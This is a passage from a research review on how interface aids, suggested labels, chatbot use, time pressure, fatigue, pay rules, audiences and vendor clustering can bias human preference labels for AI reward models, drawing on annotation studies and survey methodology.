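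Whether this improves the labels depends on what the list includes. Someone who forgot to consider accuracy will probably choose better after a reminder, but a list that mentions repetition and irrelevance and omits warmth could make annotators undervalue a kind answer. Coyne's distinction between annotators' roles also applies here. A developer who wants annotators to apply company standards should list those standards, while one who wants to learn what users care about should probably ask for an overall judgment first.

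### Splitting answers into claims

Some tools rearrange the answers to make them easier to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims. The interface lists the claims from both answers side by side, shows less relevant ones in lighter grey, and links similar claims with a keyword. Annotators can open this view with a button and can always read the original text.

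For the landlord emails, "The lease requires repairs within seven days" might appear as a separate line on the right with nothing similar on the left. An annotator would be more likely to notice it there than in the middle of a paragraph. The list would not show that one email sounds polite and the other threatening, and Shi and colleagues say the tool is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

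In a test of the tool, 160 people each compared five pairs of answers with it and five without it. "Accuracy" was 66.3% with the tool and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). Among people who were not fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 points. Judgments took an average of 18 seconds longer with the tool.

Answers counted as accurate if they matched existing labels in a public Anthropic dataset. The people who made those labels had compared full texts on an ordinary page, so the result means that the tool brought participants closer to what other people had chosen without it. This is some reassurance that the tool didn't push participants towards unusual choices, and it may have reduced careless mistakes. The result can't show that the tool helped people find errors the earlier annotators had missed, because a participant who spotted the invented lease clause would count as wrong if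 the original annotator had believed it.

The whole study also used only ten pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues excluded pairs that needed specialist knowledge or differed greatly in length, so it is hard to say how the tool would perform on a more typical mix of pairs.

In a smaller study of 36 people, the full tool scored 66.7%, a version without links 65.7%, and a version without grey shading 63%. Each figure comes from 108 judgments, so the largest difference is about four judgments, which is too few to tell which feature helps.

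Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could introduce its own bias, because software determines which claims look important. If it printed the lease clause in pale grey, annotators might skip it. One participant warned that people might stop reading the text as a whole. Both problems could affect every annotator in the same way, in which case checks of agreement between annotators would miss them.

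### Labels suggested by a model

Suggesting the label itself is a stronger form of guidance. Developers may hope that correcting a model's suggestion will be quicker than labelling from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment (they recorded their predictions in advance) with 410 annotators, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The annotators were not giving preference labels, but marking themes also requires interpretation.

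The main part used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". Some worked without help, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as a line of text, as a line that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people judged each excerpt in each version.

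Annotators took longer with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 seconds with highlighted options, and 78 or 79 seconds with a line of text. Those given suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for some of the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but did no better on test questions that most people had agreed on in an earlier trial.

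Without suggestions, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen were applied by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. The share applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the page highlighted the options in advance. A developer who measured quality by agreement would have seen a large improvement.

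GPT-4's influence on the annotators also changed the apparent findings about the community. Without help, annotators marked 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing that people based their vaccination decisions on data, compared with 19 when they had text suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then tested GPT-4 against the human labels by calculating its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that it found. A perfect score is 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

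### Anchoring and other reasons to accept a suggestion

Schroeder and colleagues link this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the question, but the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

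A suggested label is different because it might be right. People may accept one because they trust the model, because they are reluctant to reject what is on the screen, or because it reminds them of something they overlooked. With 20 labels to consider for every excerpt, unassisted annotators probably missed some that they would have endorsed on reflection, so part of the increase from 40% to over 80% could be an improvement.

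The experiment does not show how large that part is, because the labels from people working alone were not necessarily correct. Researchers could find out more by mixing in suggestions they know to be wrong. If people rejected most of those, they would still be using their own judgment, but if they accepted wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, they would be relying on the model. Researchers could also compare the people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those who saw Llama's. If both groups were correcting oversights, their labels should have become more alike, including on excerpts where the two models disagreed.

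Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview the same people every year. Interviewers sometimes read out last year's answer, such as a job title, and ask whether it is still correct. This removes many false changes, because people often describe the same job in different words. It may also hide real changes, since agreeing takes less effort than giving a new description. Unlike a suggested label, which comes from a model, last year's answer came from the respondent.

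In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues report that people accepted more incorrect AI suggestions when they had to correct the ones they rejected. This resembles the motivated misreporting that may explain why annotators favoured answers that ended an item early.

For preference labels, the equivalent would be marking one of the two emails as "recommended". If annotators follow such marks as often as they followed GPT-4's labels, the reward model will mostly learn the recommending AI's preferences.

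### AI critiques

A critique leaves more of the decision to the annotator than a suggested label does. It might point out that the user never mentioned a lease, without saying which email is better. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) proposes using language models to summarise long answers and mark possible problems for annotators, but does not test the idea. Of the six feedback interfaces Shi compares, only *DxHF* uses a language model to rework what annotators read.

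OpenAI has tested whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people who saw such critiques of a summary identified about 50% more flaws than people who did not. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people working with an AI critic caught about as many programming errors as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent errors.

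These results don't establish that critiques lead to better preferences. If the critic finds more flaws in one of two equally flawed answers, that answer could seem worse. Annotators can also check some critiques more easily than others. They can confirm that the user never mentioned a lease by rereading the request, but they have no such way to check a claim that the short email "lacks authority", and may adopt the critic's taste as their own.

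### Chatbots that nobody asked annotators to use

Annotators may also get suggestions from a chatbot without telling the developer. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved a language model. In a later experiment, they and other researchers estimated the figure at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking people not to use language models and making the text harder to copy.

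Both experiments involved writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Choosing the better of two emails takes much less effort than writing, so annotators may have less reason to cheat. But many preference tasks now include long answers, specialist subjects and a written justification, and chatbots have become far more capable since 2023. An annotator can paste both emails into a chatbot and get a choice and a fluent justification in seconds.

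Schroeder and colleagues could measure GPT-4's influence because they knew what it had suggested to each person. When annotators consult a chatbot privately, the developer doesn't know which one they used or what it recommended, and the dataset records the chatbot's preference as a human one.

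## Time pressure, fatigue and pay

Annotators have more reason to accept a suggested label or consult a chatbot when they are tired, rushed or badly paid. These conditions can also change how they judge the answers. No published randomised experiment appears to have varied the time limit or the pay for preference labels on AI answers and measured the effect on the labels. The argument for an effect is based on a theory of how people make quick choices and on experiments with other tasks.

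### Speed and accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. Suppose an annotator is comparing the two landlord emails, and A is better. The annotator keeps a mental tally of the evidence, which starts at zero. Each detail moves the tally up (towards A) or down (towards B), and on average it drifts towards A. The annotator picks A if the tally reaches a, and B if it reaches −a. The probability of picking the better email is

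P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²)),

where v is the strength of the evidence, a is the amount the annotator requires before choosing, and s is the noise.

If va/s² is 1, the annotator picks A 88% of the time. An annotator in a hurry settles for less evidence, which means a lower value of a. Halving a reduces the figure to 73%.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this model reduces to Bradley-Terry if we ignore how long the choice took. The score difference is 2va/s², so halving a cuts it from 2 to 1, even though the emails are the same. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes a similar link between caution and sensitivity to rewards. A developer who sees only the choices can't tell a small difference in quality from a large one that people judged in haste.

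Collecting more hasty labels is a poor substitute for collecting careful ones. In this example, a hasty choice takes about 30% as long as a careful one, so a developer could collect three hasty choices in about the time of one careful choice. The majority of three hasty annotators would pick A 82% of the time, still below the 88% for one careful annotator. The time saved would also be smaller in practice, because every annotator has to read both emails before choosing.

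Haste does more damage if the annotator leans towards one answer from the start. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) covers this version of the model, in which the tally can start closer to one limit than the other. Suppose B looks more thorough at first glance, so the tally starts a quarter of the way from zero to the careful annotator's limit for B.

| | A chosen, no initial leaning | A chosen, initial leaning towards B |
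|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 88% | 79% |
| Hasty annotator (half the evidence) | 73% | 46% |

The same leaning lowers the careful annotator's chance of picking A by 9 percentage points and the hasty annotator's by 28, so the hasty annotator now picks B more often than A. Extra labels then make the result worse, since the majority of three hasty annotators would pick A only 43% of the time. If the model applies to preference labels, time pressure should strengthen the influence of anything that creates a first impression, such as length, position or a "recommended" mark.

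The model describes how people weigh evidence but doesn't cover how they read. An annotator who skips the second half of email B may never see the invented lease clause, however long they deliberate afterwards.

### Experiments with time limits

The most relevant experiment is in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), where some judges read arguments for competing answers before choosing one. The time limit was 60 seconds at first. After several judges complained, the researchers raised it to 90 seconds for half of the questions, and accuracy increased only slightly. They later tried 120 seconds, but the extra time most clearly helped judges who saw no arguments. These limits cover a narrow range, so much shorter or longer ones could have a larger effect.

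Simple tasks need very little time. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long crowdworkers could view a picture before classifying it. With a one-second limit, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of workers in an earlier project with no limit. The comparison is weak because the two projects used different pictures. Recognising an animal is also much quicker than checking two long answers for mistakes.

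Time pressure can also affect how people use advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which analysed 302 participants, time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and made people worse at judging when to follow an AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) randomly assigned people to work with or without an on-screen timer. With or without the timer, people who saw the AI's advice first were quicker and more likely to over-rely on it than those who saw it later.

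The largest effect appears in Jenke and King's survey research, described earlier, where people given two seconds to answer contradicted themselves about as often as if they had flipped a coin. Developers are unlikely to set a limit that short, but annotators may choose to work almost as fast.

### What a fast label means

In the drift-diffusion model, people choose quickly when the evidence is strong. An annotator might pick A within seconds because the lease clause in B is obviously wrong. Developers who discard suspiciously fast labels may therefore lose some sound judgments.

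Studies of crowdworkers suggest that speed can help identify some careless work but is a poor measure of quality. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), everyone who spent less than 500 seconds judging 30 documents was less than 80% accurate. Among those who took longer, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found lower accuracy among both the fastest and the slowest judgments. People chose their own pace in these studies, so slow workers may have been confused, distracted or working on harder items.

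*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether response times could improve a reward model. It used comparisons of AI answers by 227 crowdworkers and treated each annotator's faster choices as stronger preferences, but this did not help. When agreement among the four annotators of each pair was used instead, the reward model's score on a separate test rose by 3 percentage points. The annotators had also rated several qualities and justified their choices, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work hid any link between speed and strength of preference.

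Annotators' speeds can differ greatly on the same task. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each annotator rated 60 pairs of AI-written stories on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across annotators. Each story was roughly 500 words, so finishing a pair in 108 seconds would require reading about 550 words per minute, even if the ratings took no time. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. A steady pace is some evidence against fatigue, but it doesn't rule out skimming throughout.

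### Long sessions

Survey researchers have good experimental evidence of fatigue. In a web survey that Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak published in 2009, people gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to questions that appeared later. The researchers had varied the order of the questions, so the questions themselves could not explain the difference.

Annotators may show the same tendency. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9 and agreement between annotators had fallen, a pattern the researchers call autopilot.

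A change in the texts could produce longer runs of the same label without any fatigue. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label grows to 60% and the others shrink to 20% each, the average is 1.8. But such a change should normally affect all three annotators, and one of them showed only a weak trend.

The only figures for preference labels are very shaky. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when annotators picked one of two answers, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 when they used the paper's own format, which also records hesitation. Each group had only five annotators. The new format was also the fastest, which is surprising because it collects more information.

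It is unclear how long annotators can safely work. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Fatigue may help explain why annotators marked fewer tweets as hateful late in a session.

### The level of pay

Pay can affect who accepts a task, how much they do and how well they do it. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), early experiments suggested that higher pay did not improve quality. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts proposed that workers judge fair pay by what the task offers, so those who receive more don't feel better paid. Later studies found that higher pay did improve quality on tasks where more effort produces better work, mainly among workers who were neither very engaged nor very disengaged.

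*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested financial incentives and clearer rules with 307 people who labelled images. Both improved the labels, but annotators took longer. For preference labels, financial incentives might lead annotators to check facts more thoroughly, but it is less obvious that they would improve judgments of which email sounds more polite.

Crowdworkers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average, but said that more pay is not always better. One said that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. The survey collected opinions and did not measure the quality of anyone's work.

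Pay may also change labels by changing who does the labelling. If a higher rate attracts lawyers, they will probably give more weight to the invented lease clause, even if no annotator works harder.

### The rule for pay

Two annotators can earn the same hourly amount but have different incentives to work quickly. An annotator paid $1 per comparison earns $15 an hour by spending four minutes on each, and $30 by spending two. An annotator on a fixed hourly wage gains nothing by going faster, unless the employer also sets a target.

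Bonuses can reward quality instead of speed. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) ran randomised experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that performance bonuses improved some tasks but not others. Their results suggest that bonuses work only if people can improve the work by trying harder. The bonus also had to be large enough to notice, but the exact standard for earning it mattered less.

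Developers who want to pay annotators for quality need a way to measure it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, offered 90 annotators a bonus worth half their base pay for passing checks hidden among comparisons of AI answers. Half of the annotators got checks that looked like ordinary comparisons but had a clear winner, and the rest got explicit instructions, such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking checks better distinguished accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

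This helps detect careless work, but it does not show that the bonus improved anyone's labels, because both groups could earn it. Liu and colleagues also propose using a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner. Checks that use such pairs are fairly safe when nearly everyone agrees, but on more debatable pairs they would penalise annotators for disagreeing with the reward model.

Paying annotators to match the majority has a similar problem. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer email A and 30% prefer B, and everyone expects A to be more popular. Ten people label the pair, and each earns 10 cents for matching the majority of the other nine. If each of the others has a 70% chance of choosing A, most of them will choose A 90% of the time. Someone who prefers B therefore expects to earn 9 cents by reporting A and 1 cent by answering honestly.

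If everyone who prefers B reports A, the data no longer show the minority preference. Agreement between two random annotators rises from 58% to 100%, which looks like an improvement in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference should have been about 0.85, but with unanimous labels it has no upper limit. The bonus could also reverse the result if most people prefer the short email but wrongly expect others to choose the long one.

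Economists and computer scientists have designed bonuses that avoid this. One, the Peer Truth Serum, pays more for matching another annotator on a less common answer. In the email example, a match on B might pay 10 cents and a match on A about 4. An annotator who prefers B may take this as a sign that B is more popular than people think, with perhaps 40% support. They would then expect to earn 4 cents by reporting B and about 2.6 by reporting A.

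Annotators have to understand a bonus rule for it to work. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, described several bonus rules in plain English to people labelling emotions in text. In what they call preliminary results, a description inspired by the Peer Truth Serum improved performance on difficult items but not on easy ones.

### Working conditions

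Reports from annotators suggest that time pressure is common. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, more than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey may have attracted workers with complaints because a union ran it, and not all respondents compared AI answers.

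Some accounts of time pressure concern the rating of AI answers. In a Guardian article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a contractor working on Google's Gemini said her time to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In 2023, workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to rate an answer from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

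Advertised pay varies widely. In *The AI Training Rate Card* of December 4, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs compared platforms advertising to US residents. For a typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. Rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Advertised rates can overstate earnings, because some working time is unpaid. In the union survey, the median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Adding three unpaid hours to 29 paid ones would reduce a $15 hourly wage to about $13.60.

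A good hourly rate doesn't prevent exhaustion if the work is insecure. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes Katya, a contractor for the data company Mercor. She liked the pay on her first project, but the project stopped after two days. Mercor then offered her another, with an introduction 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026), contractors for Uber's AI training business describe a similar mix of high pay and chaotic scheduling.

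Companies also monitor the work. According to Futurism, Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. This software can record how long someone works, but a developer would need other evidence to know how carefully they read.

Some of the material annotators see is distressing. *"AI Is African Intelligence"* (Koebler, 2026) describes poorly paid Kenyan workers who moderate content and work on sex chatbots as well as AI training. Most public evidence of psychological harm comes from moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

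### The rater-state hypothesis

Strain could affect what annotators prefer as well as how carefully they choose. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under sustained strain come to favour answers that immediately acknowledge emotion, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's feelings and delay practical advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity".

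Suppose a user writes that their landlord is evicting them a week after their father's death. One answer spends three paragraphs on how unbearable this must be, and another offers condolences before explaining how to contest the eviction. If the hypothesis is right, an annotator would be more likely to choose the first answer after weeks of reading about abuse and suicide than before. If many annotators shifted this way, their labels would be skewed in the same direction, unlike errors from random carelessness.

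Strain might come from annotators' earlier safety work or from distressing conversations among the answers they compare. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, all untested.

| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Annotators increasingly prefer validating answers the more distressing content they see | Developers' private records of individual annotators over time |
| Models show the pattern most in replies about trauma and loneliness, and least in replies to factual questions | Answers from public models |
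| Models trained under different annotation conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models with known differences in annotators or their conditions |
| Affected models offer much more validation than redirection to advice or resources | The same |
| On prompts between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models lean towards support | The same |

Only the first prediction is directly about annotators. The second would be weak evidence even if it proved correct, because a rested annotator would also want more sympathy in a reply about a bereavement than in one about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with training that makes a model warmer by the same amount on every topic, but a sensible developer would not aim for that. They acknowledge that companies might also make models emotionally engaging on purpose.

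The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Distressed or exhausted annotators might lose patience with long expressions of sympathy and choose the shorter, more practical answer.

The planned pilot study would check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether strain caused the style. It would use 200 prompts to compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, from successive stages of training. The AI model GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, supplied preference ratings for the comparisons newly generated for that training.

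A more direct test would randomly assign annotators to stressful or neutral conditions and then have them judge the same answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such studies, but note that these would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

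## Interviewers, observers and knowing that one is training an AI

Annotators usually sit alone at a screen, but other people review their labels, pay for them and build products with them. An annotator who expects a reviewer to check a choice may pick the answer that is easier to defend. One who is thinking of everyone who will use the finished chatbot may pick a more responsible answer than they would want for themselves. Survey researchers have long studied such audience effects, mainly by comparing interviews with forms that people fill in alone. The closest experiments on AI training used a bargaining game in which some players knew their decisions would train an AI.

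### How an audience changes an answer

In the four-step account of answering a question, people finish by matching their answer to one of the options, and they can also edit it at this point. Someone who didn't vote may tell an interviewer that they did, because voting sounds better. Survey researchers use the term "social desirability bias" for the tendency to give answers that others would approve of.

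An annotator might edit a label in much the same way. Suppose they privately prefer the long email to the landlord, which cites an invented lease clause, because the bluff might get the tap repaired sooner. If a reviewer will read their justification, they may well choose the short, honest email instead.

The channel through which people answer, called the mode, also affects how well they take in the question. Telephone respondents have to remember the options and tend to favour the last ones they heard, while people reading a list tend to favour the first. Comparing two emails read aloud would be harder still, because by the end of the second an annotator might have forgotten whether the first set a deadline.

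Jäckle and colleagues tried to separate these influences in an experiment for the European Social Survey, which compared telephone with face-to-face interviews. Whether people heard the options or read them from a card made no difference to the errors in their answers. The interviewer's presence mattered, and people on the telephone were far more likely to give socially desirable answers than people with an interviewer in the room. Perhaps telephone respondents were more wary of a stranger they couldn't see. If so, a remote reviewer whom an annotator never meets could still strongly influence the annotator's judgments.

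### Telephone, automated voice and web form

In most comparisons of survey modes, different people may respond in each mode, and researchers rarely know which answers are true. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, surveyed recent university graduates about their academic records. To address both problems, they randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form, then checked the answers against the university's files.

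People using the web form reported more sensitive information than people talking to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated voice fell between the two. This is strong evidence that an interviewer can make people less truthful about themselves, because the files show whose answers were wrong.

Answers to opinion questions can differ greatly between survey modes, but there are no records to check them against. In 2014 the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer by telephone or on the web. ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect* reports that people on the telephone were 18 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. These two gaps are much larger than the average across Pew's 60 questions,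 which was about 5.5 points.

One of Pew's questions was closer to annotation because it asked people to rate someone else. Among Republicans, 72% of web respondents had a very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton, compared with 53% of telephone respondents. People seem to judge more harshly when they don't have to tell anyone their answer. By analogy, an annotator might give a poor answer a 1 in private but a 3 when explaining the score to a colleague. If this raised the scores of all poor answers equally, it would narrow the gaps between scores but rarely change which answer scored higher.

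Annotators work mostly through web forms, with no interviewer, and surveys suggest that people edit their answers least in this mode. Annotators may still edit theirs to suit an employer, because they work under an account that someone else can suspend, whereas a survey respondent normally loses nothing by giving an unpopular answer.

Developers could also collect judgments by voice, perhaps with an AI asking the questions. The automated system in the 2008 experiment is the nearest precedent, but it was much less like a person than a current voice assistant is. An AI that responds warmly to some answers and probes other answers could influence people more than the recording in that experiment did.

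### The interviewer's race

People also respond to who is asking. In 1988 Barbara Anderson, Brian Silver and Paul Abramson reported that Black Americans interviewed before an election were more likely to vote if their interviewer was Black than if their interviewer was white. An interview may therefore change later behaviour as well as answers. However, face-to-face interviewers often work near where they live, so their race can correlate with the respondent's neighbourhood. This makes the evidence weaker than if interviewers had been randomly assigned.

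Darren Davis and Brian Silver found that Black respondents answered fewer factual questions about politics correctly when the interviewer was white, even though respondents had little reason to tailor their answers to such questions. The finding fits research on stereotype threat, in which people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group.

The result suggests that an audience can impair how people think through an answer, as well as how they report it. An annotator who feels that a reviewer expects them to fail might check facts less effectively, even while trying harder. This inference comes from a survey about political knowledge, and it may not apply to annotators, who often know little about their reviewers.

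### Shifts in the average and differences between groups

Researchers use the term interviewer effect for two problems that need different remedies. If every interviewer makes people more likely to claim that they voted, the turnout estimate will be too high no matter how many interviewers there are. If some interviewers raise the estimate and others lower it, the errors can cancel out over many interviewers, but the estimate is still less certain.

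The same applies to annotators grouped by vendor. Suppose trainers at half the vendors stress accuracy, and 75% of the annotators there prefer the short landlord email, A. Trainers at the other half stress thoroughness, and 45% of the annotators there prefer A. The average across many vendors is 60%, but a developer who hires one vendor will see either 75% or 45%.

The intraclass correlation, r, measures this similarity within groups as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example, each vendor is 15 percentage points from the average, so the variance between vendors is 0.15² = 0.0225. The total variance of a yes/no choice with a 60% average is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so r is 0.0225 / 0.24, or about 0.09.

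The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of an average. For equal groups of n people who each give one label,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and an r of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the average of the 1,000 labels is only as precise as the average of about 48 independent ones (1,000 / 20.9). If the annotators split evenly between the two emails, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points instead of 3.

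The loss is so large because there are only five groups. Hiring more people within each group gives a better estimate of that group's leaning, but still leaves only five leanings to average. At an r of 0.1, five groups can never provide more information than 50 independent people would. If the same 1,000 annotators worked in 100 groups of ten, they would provide as much information as 526 independent people.

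Nobody has measured r for RLHF annotators, and the result depends heavily on it. A value of 0.1 means vendors differ about as much as in the example above, where the share choosing A is 45% at some and 75% at others. Robert Groves and Lou Magilavy found much lower values in telephone surveys, averaging about 0.01 across interviewers. With that figure, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 would provide about as much information as 334 independent people. A vendor that trains annotators for weeks may influence them more than an interviewer influences a respondent in one call, but how much more is unknown.

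Real annotation also violates the formula's assumptions. Groups differ in size, and most annotators give many labels. Labels from the same person resemble one another, which would further reduce the information they provide. A reward model also learns from thousands of different pairs, so the correlation that matters is in annotators' general leanings, such as a taste for long answers, rather than in their choices on any one pair.

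Clustering alone does not change the expected average. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a condition affects 20% of labels and raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 points. The average rises by 3 points whether r is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. But clustering hides the change, because a developer could hardly notice a 3-point shift with a margin of error of 14 points.

A developer with a single vendor can't separate the two problems at all, because every label shares the vendor's leaning.

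### Who takes the interviewer's place

Annotation has no interviewer, but several people and features of the page may play a similar part. The table shows what supports each comparison.

| In annotation | Possible effect on the labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who checks labels | Annotators choose the answer that is easier to defend | Inferred from survey experiments with and without interviewers |
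| A team lead | Members of a team come to judge alike | Inferred from differences between survey interviewers |
| A vendor | Annotators at the same company share a leaning | A hypothesis, with no measured value of r |
| The requester's name | Annotators guess what that company wants | Inferred from social desirability bias |
| A visible quality score | Annotators move towards whatever raises the score | Inferred from how people respond to incentives |
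| Voice instead of text | Comparisons are harder, and a listener may inhibit people | Tested on survey answers, inferred for preference labels |
| A notice that the labels train an AI | Annotators teach the AI a norm | Tested in a bargaining game, inferred for preference labels |

An audience can sometimes improve judgments. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who have to justify their decisions tend to think more carefully if they don't know what their audience believes, but tend to conform if they do. This suggests that a reviewer who asks "Why did you choose B?" could improve a label, but that annotators who know the reviewer dislikes long answers would mostly choose short ones.

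Team leads could create the differences between groups that the design effect describes. Two leads may explain the same guidelines differently, just as two interviewers may stress different words in the same question. If one lead tells the team that an invented clause is an automatic fail and the other calls it a minor fault, the two teams will label every email with an invented clause differently.

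Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to press reports that large AI companies rely on a few outside firms, whose staff share policies, software and schedules. They describe correlated judgments under these conditions as plausible but unproven. Public sources don't show which annotators moved between tasks or what they had seen before.

An on-screen quality score can have the same effect as pay tied to agreement, even without a bonus, if annotators fear losing work when their score falls. The harm depends on how the company calculates the score. Annotators scored on factual checks may learn to read more closely, while those scored on agreement with a reviewer's taste will learn to match it.

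The requester's name gives less precise guidance. An annotator who recognises a company with a reputation for caution might reject an explanation of how to pick a lock, even though the guidelines allow it. The same annotator might accept it for a company that advertises an unfiltered chatbot. Hiding the name would not completely remove its influence, since annotators may guess it from the style of the answers.

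### Turning down money to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, which economists and psychologists use to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

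Responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Apparently, they would rather lose a little money than reward someone who treats them badly.

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder. They received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from another person. Treiman and colleagues counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

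The second experiment had 335 participants. One group again trained an AI for their own later session. Another group learned that only other participants would encounter the AI, and a control group heard nothing about training.

In both experiments, people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates but don't give the numbers, so the size of each effect is approximate, calculated from their test statistics. The table expresses the extra rejections in standard deviations, which measure how much rejection rates varied among participants.

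| Who would meet the AI | People in training and control groups | Extra rejections of unfair offers | Extra rejections of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 and 103 | 0.36 | No significant difference |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 and 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 and 101 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

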